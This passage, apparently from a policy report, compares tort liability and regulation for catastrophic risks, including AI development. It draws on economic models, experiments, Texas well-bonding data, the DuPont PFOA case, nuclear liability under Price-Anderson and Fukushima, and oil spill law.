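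Under strict liability, a lenient rule can still lead to ideal care if precautions also reduce the size of the harm. For example, the dam owner with $60 million would not pay $1 million for warnings and flood barriers. If a rule makes him install them, the worst flood does $50 million of harm instead of $190 million. He can pay $50 million, so he now has a proper incentive to make the flood less likely too. The regulator has to know about warnings and barriers but can leave decisions about the spillway to him. This works for firms that can't pay in full but not for firms that avoid being sued.

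### Rules that encourage an activity

Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider activities that are worth more to society than to the company doing them, such as developing new medicines. They assume that the government can't subsidize the company to make up the difference. Regulators and courts both sometimes mistake safe products for unsafe ones, and unsafe products for safe ones.

Suppose a vaccine comes in safe and unsafe versions, and an accident does $100 million of harm. The unsafe version has a 10% chance of an accident unless the company spends $4 million on a precaution. The safe version has a 5% chance with or without the precaution. Courts misjudge which version a company has 20% of the time. Companies with the unsafe version will then take the precaution only if damages are at least $50 million, because at that level the expected payment without it is 10% × 80% × $50 million, or $4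 million, which equals the cost of the precaution.

Companies with the safe version don't need the precaution, but they now expect to pay $500,000 because of court errors. A company that would earn less than that won't make the vaccine, even if it is worth $20 million to society. A regulator that reviews each vaccine in advance can help by reducing liability for the ones it classifies as safe.

How far approval should reduce liability depends on whether the vaccines that the regulator wrongly approves are worth more than the harm they are expected to do. An unsafe vaccine without the precaution does $10 million of expected harm. If a vaccine is worth $20 million, society gains even when the regulator approves an unsafe one, so approval should remove liability entirely. If it is worth $8 million, approval should only reduce damages, so that the remaining liability discourages some of the wrongly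 approved vaccines. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that vaccines and drugs may belong in the first group. They put aircraft maintenance in the second, since flying isn't worth the expected harm if airlines neglect their planes.

Their model leaves out companies that can't pay. This matters when applying it to catastrophes, because courts in the model can set damages as high as they need to.

### Should obeying the rule excuse a firm?

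Obeying a safety rule should generally not excuse a firm from liability for catastrophic harm. If compliance is a defence, firms have no legal reason to do more than the rule requires, so the regulator has to set the rule at the right level. Critics say regulators lack the knowledge to do that. If firms remain liable even when they comply, a rule set well below the ideal can still be useful.

The defence also weakens the incentive to take care for the firms that respond best to liability. Suppose the regulator in the $10 million example underestimates the harm tenfold and requires $115 of care. The firm with $80,000 would spend no more than that anyway, so the defence doesn't change its behaviour, but it takes away the little that victims could have collected. A firm that had $10 million and was certain to be sued would spend $138 without the defence. With the defence it spends $115, and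 the expected harm rises from $10 to $100.

Some scholars think compliance with regulation should protect a firm from liability. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci cite Peter Huber and W. Kip Viscusi, who argued in the 1980s that regulators are better than juries at deciding how much risk society should accept. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks injury claims against its maker. As the vaccine example shows, such protection can make sense only if the product is worth more than the harm it would do without precautions, or if the regulator is almost always right.

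Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose a broad liability shield for AI like Section 230, which protects online platforms in the US from liability for what their users post. They are also wary of the narrower defence that some AI laws now give companies that follow approved standards. They worry that companies would stop looking for better precautions while the field is still learning which ones work, but they leave open whether some version would be worth having. Courts can already treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which gives a careful company some protection but doesn't guarantee that it will avoid liability.

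A partial defence that reduces damages is easier to justify than one that removes liability. Weil's hypothetical AI system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $2 billion. By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's test, approval should remove the developer's liability only if the system is worth more than that to society even without precautions. A popular system might be worth that much, but a regulator would need a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe to know whether it passes the test.

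### Who finds out about a new risk?

In most of these models, either the firm or the regulator already knows the danger. With a new technology, somebody has to discover the danger first, and for advanced AI that will usually be the developer.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability because it covers a developer that uses a dangerous model inside the company, fails to protect a model from theft or releases one for anyone to download. The rules for defective products would miss many of these cases. When a model does something like theft or fraud, he would also let the victim take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, so that the victim doesn't have to find the flaw in the company's work.

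He still thinks liability law gives developers a reason to avoid investigating and disclosing risks, and that no change to the law can fully remove that reason. An abstract of his June 2026 draft, published by The ALI Adviser, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects.

In a hypothetical example, a developer can pay $1 million for a test that has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Left unrepaired, the flaw has a 20% chance of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm. Fixing it costs $40 million and cuts that chance to 5%. The test is worth doing because it saves society an average of $2.5 million after the costs of testing and repair.

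Suppose that under a negligence rule, a developer that tests and repairs owes nothing if an accident still happens. It expects to spend $5 million on testing and repairs. Without the test, the expected harm is $10 million, but the developer pays only if the victims can prove that a reasonable company would have found the flaw. If they have a 30% chance of proving it, the developer expects to pay $3 million, so it doesn't run the test. It would run the test only if that chance were above 50%.

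Strict liability does better here because the developer expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't test and $7.5 million if it does. It therefore tests if it has more than about $333 million to lose. This supports Weil against Ramakrishnan, at least on the decision to test. Van der Merwe and colleagues also list strict liability for certain risks as a possible remedy, along with laws that require companies to investigate and treat investigation as evidence of care.

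Disclosure is a harder problem for Weil. Under strict liability, a developer that finds a flaw has a reason to fix it but little reason to tell anyone, since its records could help victims trace an accident to its model. Other developers may never learn that their models have the same flaw.

### Tort law at the centre or in support

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role. They would choose regulation if they could have only one, and they want liability to fill the gap until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. Weil wants liability at the centre, with other measures to fill its gaps. He was still arguing for liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance at a February 2026 event, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

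One of their arguments against him is that liability relies on each company's own judgment, so the most optimistic developer takes the risk. Suppose five developers consider the same project, which is worth $80 million to each and carries an expected harm of $100 million. None of them should start it. If they estimate the harm at $60 million, $85 million, $100 million, $120 million and $135 million, the average is right, but the first company goes ahead because its estimate is below $80 million. A rule applies to all five whatever they believe.

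Weil relies on compulsory insurance here, since an insurer that doubted the first company's estimate would charge it more. But the company could buy from whichever insurer was most optimistic, so its insurer might underestimate the risk too.

Weil also accepts that liability has gaps. Damages are hard to collect from companies in other countries without a treaty, and private lawsuits start to fail if governments take over AI development. Companies may also be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state, so he would consider security rules and government help against such attacks.

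His objection to regulators is strongest against rules that tell developers how to build a safe system. It is much weaker against a rule that requires developers to test for particular dangers, report the results and let outside experts check the work. A regulator can write that rule without knowing the answers, and would learn from the reports.

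## Experiments and data on whether liability makes firms careful

Weil and his critics disagree about how much to rely on liability, but they all assume that a firm takes more care when it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments, where students can lose money they were given, and by following real firms before and after a change in their potential liability.

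### Students with money at risk

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, ran an experiment with 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany. The students first earned their stake by adding up two-digit numbers for five minutes, so that the money would feel like their own. The experimenters then paired each potential injurer, who had 40 tokens, with a potential victim, who had 30 tokens in some sessions and 50 in others. Six tokens were worth one euro.

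The game lasted five rounds, and the students played it twice. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out the victim's tokens, and the injurer could cut that chance to 1% by paying one token. Nobody else could see whether he paid. Each student made decisions as if he were the injurer and learned his real role only at the end of the game.

Under strict liability, the injurer had to replace the victim's loss as far as his own tokens allowed. Under negligence, he had to do so only if he had not paid for safety in that round. In a third set of sessions, he owed nothing. Buying safety always raised the pair's expected total, because one token spent on it reduced expected harm by 1.2 tokens when the victim had 30 tokens and by 2 when the victim had 50. An injurer who cared only about his own money would buy safety every time under either liability rule and never without liability.

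| Share of decisions to buy safety | Victim has 30 tokens | Victim has 50 tokens | Prediction for a selfish injurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 100% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 100% |

Liability made students more careful, and the difference between strict liability and negligence was small enough to be due to chance. But the students bought safety about half the time when they had nothing to gain from it, and did not buy it about a third of the time when doing so was profitable.

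The two columns don't test the judgment-proof problem, even though an injurer with 40 tokens can't fully repay a victim who has lost 50, because every injurer had enough tokens to make safety worth buying. Under strict liability, safety saves the injurer 4% of what he would lose in an accident, so it is worth a token as long as he has at least 25. Under negligence it saves him 5%, so he needs only 20. The injurers never had fewer than 35. A later paper on accidents with several injurers, *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, calls the lack of an insolvency effect striking, but the theory predicts it for these numbers. A test would need poorer injurers. Someone with 22 tokens left, for example, would save 0.88 tokens by buying safety under strict liability and 1.1 under negligence, so he should buy it only under negligence.

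The stakes were also tiny. When the victim had 30 tokens, an injurer under strict liability gained an average of 0.2 tokens, or about 3 cents, by buying safety. The students' choices are therefore weak evidence of how a company facing a bill for millions would behave.

After the game, the students rated their own selfishness on a scale from 0 to 6. Without liability, students were about 16 percentage points less likely to buy safety for each extra point on the scale. Under either liability rule, the rating made no clear difference. Liability therefore mainly changed the behavior of the selfish students. If companies that answer to shareholders behave more like the selfish students than like the average student, the experiment understates the effect of liability on firms.

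An earlier experiment found a difference between the two rules. Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), in *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, let people choose how much care to buy instead of offering a yes-or-no choice. According to Angelova and colleagues, people under negligence spent what the standard required for all 35 rounds, as long as the standard was ideal or not far above it. Under strict liability they spent too much in the early rounds and too little in the later ones. People under negligence know how much they are expected to spend, but under strict liability they have to work it out themselves, and many rounds without an accident may make the danger seem smaller than it is. This favours negligence only if the court announces the right standard in advance, which is unlikely with a new technology.

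Kornhauser and Schotter's accidents cost the injurer money but hurt nobody, and people may behave differently with a real victim in the room. In *Laws and Norms*, people chose between actions that benefited them but could impose losses on strangers, sometimes under liability rules whose penalties were too weak to deter anyone. Even the weak rules made people give more weight to the strangers' losses, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. Angelova and colleagues found a hint of the opposite in the second game, where students with no liability bought more safety when the victim had more to lose, but students under liability did not. If *Laws and Norms* is right, a law can do some good even when a firm is too poor to fear its penalties, provided the people running the firm care what it requires.

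A student in these experiments also can't move his money out of reach before the accident, as the oil shippers did, because the experimenters decide how much each injurer has. Only data on real firms can show how owners respond when they can choose how much money to leave within reach.

### Why the data cover small harms

Field studies need harms that happen often enough for a change in their rate to be detectable. Suppose an industry has 50 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year. The industry would average one catastrophe every 20 years. If a new law halved the risk, a researcher comparing the 200 years before the law with the 200 years after it would expect ten catastrophes and then five, and a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

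All the field studies below concern repeated, moderate harms such as leaking wells and factory emissions. Their results may overstate or understate how careful liability makes firms when the harm would be catastrophic. A firm cannot pay damages beyond its assets, which should weaken its motive for care more as the harm grows. But a manager who is unconcerned about a fine for a leaking well may fear an explosion that would kill his staff and end his career.

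### Making Texas drillers insure

Oil and gas wells provide plenty of data. An operator has to plug a well at the end of its life, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. Before 2002, a fifth of Texas operators took in less than about $27,000 a year (in 2010 dollars). A firm that small could go bankrupt and leave its unplugged wells to the state as "orphans".

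In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every operator post a bond, a form of insurance against clean-up costs that the operator fails to pay. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the law's effects. The law applied to each firm when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates drilling, assigns the renewal month, so firms could not delay the bond by choosing a later month. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that didn't need them yet, in the same month and at the same oil price.

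Many small firms left the industry. The table gives the share of firms in each size group that left each year, as estimated in the online appendix to Boomhower's article. Years run from March to February.

| Firm size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
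| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest firms were already leaving faster than usual in 2001, perhaps because the law had passed by then. Across all firms, the rule raised the exit rate by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the method. When Boomhower used Louisiana producers as a comparison group, the estimate was 7.5 points.

Most of the production moved to other firms. Of the better leases held by the smallest three-fifths of firms, 12.8% changed operator in the year of the bond rule, compared with 3.9% in the years around it. The smallest four-fifths of firms produced about 5% less once they had bonds. Renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect on output.

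Pollution fell too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65% and violations of water-protection rules by 25%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

These environmental results come from comparing earlier and later years rather than from the staggered renewal dates, so another change at about the same time could explain part of them. Boomhower listed every other rule the commission changed in 2001 and 2002, and they were mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which gives a 51% fall in blowouts, but the standard error implies a range from about 5% to 97%. The orphan-well result is more solid. The share of departing firms that left any orphan wells fell from about 8% by 4.7 percentage points using Texas data alone, and by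 4.6 points relative to Louisiana.

It is harder to tell whether drillers became more careful or the careless ones left. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Both changes would be gains in Shavell's model. But a government that wants existing operators to behave better needs to know how much of the effect came from better practices.

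The Texas rule is a form of compulsory insurance, so its effect depends on how much insurers know about each company. The insurers based their prices on each company's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when such pricing and monitoring outweigh insured customers' weaker motive to be careful. He cites other cases in which insurers priced risk too low to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because nobody else disciplines the firm. That prediction comes from economic theory and case studies. The Texas data can't confirm it, because insurers there had years of records on wells, and no insurer has such records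 for a disaster that has never happened.

Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argued in 2011 that insurance may succeed for underground fuel tanks where fines and inspections fail, because small owners can escape fines through bankruptcy and inspectors can't check every tank. Tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are risky, so this case has the same limit as the Texas one.

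The Texas bonds were also small. A company with 100 wells or more had to post $250,000, at most $2,500 a well, or about a tenth of what plugging would cost. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that state bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states studied. The Texas rule still had a large effect on the firms with the least to lose, even though it made them responsible for only part of the harm.

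### Moving the danger to a poorer company

A company can also avoid a clean-up bill by selling the well. Suppose a well will earn $10,000 a year for three more years and then cost $100,000 to plug. The well is worth minus $70,000 to a large company that will have to plug it, but $30,000 to a small company that expects to be bankrupt by then. The large company would gain by giving the well away, or even by paying someone less than $70,000 to take it.

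Firms may also sell old wells for an innocent reason, since a small firm with lower running costs may be able to keep them going for longer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tried to separate the two motives using records of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Low-earning wells change hands more often, usually going to a smaller firm.

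Transferred wells produced about as much in later years as wells that stayed with their owners, but they were less likely to be plugged once they stopped producing. Five years after a transfer, the gap among non-producing wells was 5 percentage points. Wells that went from a large firm to a small one were about 9 points less likely to be plugged than wells that large firms kept.

Firm size explains only part of that gap, because wells that small firms had owned all along were only about 4 points behind. Sellers may be choosing buyers who won't plug the wells. They may also be selling the wells that are hardest to plug, a job any owner would put off. The study shows that the clean-up tends not to happen after a sale, but it can't show how many sellers intended that. The pattern suggests that Boomhower's earlier result is incomplete, because a bond can move good leases from small firms to large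 ones while bad wells keep moving the other way.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins made a similar argument about the wider economy in 1990. They linked the growth of small firms in hazardous industries to large companies' efforts to protect their assets from lawsuits by having small firms do the dangerous work. Small firms multiply for many other reasons, so a trend across industries is weaker evidence than records that follow a single well from one owner to the next.

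Owners can also put dangerous operations in a subsidiary. Some appeals courts had been willing to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution under the federal law on toxic waste sites, and others had not. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court overruled the stricter courts, which gave parents more protection in those courts' regions and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling.

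Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The plants spent less on reducing pollution and didn't produce more. Sussman (2019), reviewing an earlier draft in *Discussion*, puts the fall in production-related abatement at 15% to 17%.

Akey and Appel found that the increase came from the poorer subsidiaries, which makes liability the likely cause. If a subsidiary with $5 million left behind a $20 million clean-up, the group stood to lose the full $20 million while the parent was liable, but only the $5 million after the ruling. The ruling changed nothing for a subsidiary with $50 million, because it could always pay the bill itself. Some unrelated trend in the affected regions might have raised emissions there, but it would be odd for that trend to affect only the subsidiaries that couldn't pay.

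US plants also report their own emissions. A plant with less to fear from a lawsuit might report more honestly, which would look like an increase in pollution. But spending on abatement fell, which makes it more likely that the increase was real.

The ruling greatly reduced what a company could lose, but the increase was only 5% to 9%, perhaps because plants still had to obey pollution permits and subsidiaries could still lose their own assets. The study measures the effect of parent liability when other rules are already in place, which is closer to the question lawmakers face than a comparison with no law at all. It supports the argument for making parent companies liable, at least where the parent can see and control what the subsidiary does.

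### A rich firm that expected to escape

DuPont had plenty of money, yet for six decades it emitted PFOA (also called C8), a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, examined whether this was a mistake from the company's point of view. They drew on internal documents that lawsuits had forced DuPont to hand over, and posted some of them, including a memo of a 1984 meeting, drinking water test results and a memo about birth defects in rats. They concluded that polluting was a rational decision.

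*Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), a summary of the research, reports that a manager working only for shareholders, even one who foresaw all the legal costs, would have chosen to pollute as long as he thought the chance of getting caught was below 19%. In the simplest form of this calculation, the manager compares the cost of preventing the pollution with the legal bill multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A break-even point of 19% means that the legal bill, valued at the time of the decision, was a little over five times the cost of prevention. If he put the chance at 5%, the bill would have had to be 20 times the cost of prevention to change his mind.

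The bill was worth so little at the time of the decision partly because it was due so much later. A later draft of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* calls the gap between emitting the chemical and paying for it the key to the case. A company that expects a 10% annual return on its money treats a $100 million payment due in 30 years as a cost of $5.7 million today. Courts can offset some of this discount by adding interest for the years between the harm and the judgment, but this works only if the interest rate is close to the company's expected return. Shavell's formula for diluted incentives has no term for delay, so it overstates the threat of a lawsuit over a disease that takes decades to appear.

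The 19% figure has weaknesses. Shapira and Zingales calculated it from what DuPont eventually had to pay, which nobody knew in the 1980s. A single case can't show how other companies behave, and they picked one that ended in famous lawsuits. They also don't know what odds the managers assumed. They call the pollution a reasonable bet because it took an unlikely series of events to make DuPont pay, and because other users of C8, such as 3M, had escaped such heavy liability as of 2017. But in 2023, 3M agreed to pay more than $10 billion to US water suppliers over the family of chemicals that includes C8. The chance of having to pay was higher than it looked, though the payment still came decades after the decision.

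Regulation didn't stop DuPont either. Shapira and Zingales argue that lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation all failed for a common reason, which is that DuPont controlled most of the information about the danger and decided when to release it. This weakens the case for combining regulation with liability. If regulators and victims depend on the same company for the facts, the two systems tend to fail together. Suppose regulators and victims each have a 50% chance of discovering a hidden danger. If they find out independently, the company escapes both 25% of the time. If they both depend on the same internal memo coming to light, it escapes both 50% of the time, so two systems are no better than one. Compulsory reporting with outside checks would reduce this risk.

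## How nuclear power, oil spills and asbestos were handled

Catastrophes are too rare to study the way Boomhower studied Texas drillers, so most of the evidence on them comes from the histories of particular industries. Nuclear power, offshore oil and asbestos differ in who could pay for the harm, who could sue, which safety rules existed before the harm and what changed afterwards.

### Nuclear power: a licence, a cap and shared insurance

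In the 1950s US utilities hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers offered too little cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay the public after an accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit. Safety depended on federal licensing. Every commercial reactor needs a licence to operate, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues.

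The money comes in layers. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these amounts for July 2025, when the scheme covered 95 reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site that had the accident | $500 million |
| Shared payments | Every reactor owner, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
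| Surcharge, if a court expects the first two layers to run out | Every reactor owner, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for the first layer of insurance. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so victims depend on this scheme. After a serious accident, they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

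The government used to carry part of the risk. In 1978 the limit on liability for a nuclear accident was $560 million, of which reactor owners would have paid $315 million, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. That year the court upheld the limit in a case brought by residents living near two planned plants. As more reactors opened, their owners' payments replaced the government's share.

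Under this scheme, the operator that has the accident pays no more per reactor than every other owner. An operator with one reactor would pay about $166 million of a $16 billion bill, or 1%, which weakens its incentive to protect the public. But the other owners have an unusually strong incentive to monitor it, since a company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

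The fund may be worth less than it looks. Earth Track, a group that campaigns against energy subsidies, points out that owners would pay over about six years and that the pool shrinks when reactors close. If money earns 10% a year, six equal payments totaling $15 billion are worth about $11 billion at the time of the accident. Some owners might not pay at all. A company that owns one reactor and little else resembles the single-ship companies in the tanker trade. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined the insurance rules for plants with this kind of owner.

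Other countries have similar laws, and international conventions date from the 1960s. The conventions generally make the operator alone liable, without proof of fault, and send claims to the courts of one country. The United States belongs to a newer one, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which came into force in 2015 and would provide up to about $57 million in additional compensation after a US accident. The Soviet Union had not joined any convention when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers in western Europe whose produce was contaminated.

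### What Three Mile Island changed

The scheme's only large test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and the insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in all, well within the first layer of coverage.

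National Geographic puts the cost of cleaning up the plant at about $1 billion, 14 times what the insurers paid for the public's claims. An operator therefore has a large financial reason to avoid a meltdown even if it never has to compensate its neighbours. The accident also showed that an operator might be unable to afford its own cleanup, and the NRC began requiring property insurance to cover it, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

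The industry responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, to inspect plants and spread good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that INPO has force because the mutual insurer that covers reactor owners' property requires them to belong. INPO normally keeps its findings private, but in one case it took warnings that a utility had ignored to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. Trout also wants AI developers to carry insurance modelled on the nuclear scheme.

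Companies rarely police one another this strictly. Reactor owners had to share the cost of any accident, and they expected another meltdown to bring tougher rules for everyone or turn the public against nuclear power.

### Does the cap weaken care?

Anthony Heyes, an economist writing for the Cato Institute (2002), calls the cap a subsidy. He argues that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. In theory the cap, like a lack of assets, leads companies to take too little care and build too many reactors. According to Heyes and Liston-Heyes in *Capping Environmental Liability*, a vice-president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that the Canadian cap, then C$75 million, had been a condition of building its Point Lepreau plant.

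Heyes accepts that regulators can stop an operator from cutting corners but doubts that they always do. In a lawsuit over Canada's liability cap, an economist testified that Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives. The economist was sure that the cap made accidents more likely but couldn't say whether the increase was 13% or 35%. In 1997 Ontario Hydro suspended production at seven reactors after a report rated their safety only "minimally acceptable".

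Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Heyes and Liston-Heyes started from insurance prices. A reactor near Toronto paid C$125,000 a year for C$75 million of cover, which implies expected claims of about C$87,500 a year after the insurer's overheads. They combined this figure with expert estimates of the worst possible accident to fit a curve showing how likely accidents of each size were. Their estimates of the subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor per year.

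The higher figures do not fit the assumptions behind them. A C$100 billion accident with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year adds C$100,000 a year to expected harm, but the reported total for that case is C$115 million. The insurance price implies that accidents big enough to reach the cap happen at most once in about 860 years. The total could reach C$115 million only if nearly all of those accidents caused C$100 billion in harm, which contradicts the one-in-a-million estimate.

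Their estimate for the United States, $2.3 million per reactor per year after Congress raised the limit in 1988, is doubtful too because it uses the same method. Heyes later called such estimates unreliable at best and admitted, "I know squat about nuclear power." The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, gives about $600,000 a year. But it assumes a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which works out to only $15,000 a year.

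The historical record allows a rough check on the size of the subsidy. Two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have each done harm on the scale of $100 billion in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is an expected $10 million per reactor per year, of which the US scheme would cover about a sixth. The remaining $8.4 million is a subsidy of about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor. This estimate may be too high for US plants, because the United States would not have licensed Chernobyl's design. Heyes thought the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For it to be 30 cents, each large reactor would have to cause a $100 billion accident about every 40 years.

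Defenders of the cap reply that bankruptcy limits what a company can pay anyway. Trout argues that a cap well above the company's own wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, does better in theory than unlimited liability. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, cites the Stanford economist Geoffrey Rothwell, who found that the Act gives victims more than the usual liability rules would.

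The reply is right about compensation. Suppose a utility with two reactors is worth $10 billion. Without the Act, victims of a $16 billion accident could collect at most $10 billion, and they would have to compete for it with the company's other creditors. Under the Act they can collect the full amount. But the utility pays only about $332 million instead of losing everything, so the cap reduces its reason to protect the public. Bankruptcy would have set about the same limit only for a company worth a few hundred million dollars. The utility would still lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, which is probably a stronger reason for care than anything it would owe its neighbours.

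Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. In 2021, the NRC had recommended extending it by ten years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's 1961 law made reactor operators strictly liable, with no cap on the amount, and required them to hold insurance or other security, which by 2011 was 120 billion yen per site (about $1.5 billion at the time). In 2008 staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, far above the height the plant was designed to withstand. TEPCO had not built new defences when a tsunami of about that height flooded the backup generators in March 2011,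 and three reactors melted down.

The law exempted operators from liability after an exceptional natural disaster, but the government refused to apply the exemption. It also kept TEPCO from collapsing by setting up a public body to lend the company money for compensation and, in 2012, buying a controlling stake. In December 2023 the government put the total cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen. TEPCO, other utilities and their customers are repaying much of that over decades, and taxpayers are covering part of it.

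The official cost of the Fukushima accident is 23.4 trillion yen, but about 8 trillion of that is for dismantling the reactors, and the US fund covers only harm to the public. The remaining 15.4 trillion yen is about $100 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, or six times the fund. Earth Track's figure of more than 15 times overstates the shortfall because it includes the dismantling. Congress would still have to find most of the money after a similar accident.

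TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, more than they could have paid. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2025.

Regulation had failed as well. Investigators for Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulators had come to serve the industry. Japan replaced them with a new authority, which required every reactor to meet stricter standards, including for tsunamis, before restarting. The accident changed safety regulation far more than liability law, which was already as strict as it could be.

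### Oil: a limit that did not bind

The US law on oil spills followed an accident in March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon could pay and spent more than $2 billion on the cleanup, but 19 years of litigation reduced a jury's award of $5 billion in punitive damages to about $500 million.

In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which combined regulation before harm with liability after it. The Act required new tankers to have double hulls and made those responsible for a spill strictly liable. It also let people sue for lost income even if the oil had not touched their property. A hotel could therefore claim for cancelled bookings, which makes suits more likely after a spill that affects a whole coast.

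For an offshore drilling site, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the operator pay all the costs of removing the oil but limits its liability for other damages. That limit was $75 million when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion.

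BP paid far more than the $75 million limit partly because the limit never applied to removal costs, on which BP spent about $14 billion, or to fines. The limit also does not apply if the operator was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and in 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. BP had already announced in 2010 that it would not rely on the limit, and under pressure from the White House it set aside $20 billion for claims. It was also one of the world's largest companies and could sell tens of billions of dollars of assets, whereas the same accident would have bankrupted a small operator even with the limit.

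The exception for breaking a safety rule connects liability to regulation, because an operator that obeys the rules keeps its liability limit. The limit therefore acts as a partial compliance defence, with the weakness discussed earlier. Tanker operators could lose their limits so easily, and states were so free to add unlimited liability of their own, that shippers acted as if the limits did not exist.

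The liability limit for offshore sites still exists. Offshore's *BOEM increases oil spill liability cap* reports that the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which oversees offshore leasing, raised it to about $134 million from January 2015, following the advice of the national commission on the spill. It was the first increase since 1990. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised it again to $167.8 million, less than 0.3% of what the spill cost BP. These increases only follow inflation, and Journal of Petroleum Technology's *BOEM Raises Liability for Oil Spills From Offshore Facilities* reports that a higher limit would need new legislation.

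Regulation changed more. Before the spill, the Minerals Management Service both collected oil revenue and enforced safety. The government split the agency so that rig inspectors no longer answer to the officials who sell leases. New rules covered well design, cementing and blowout preventers (valves meant to seal an out-of-control well), and required companies to run formal safety programmes with outside audits.

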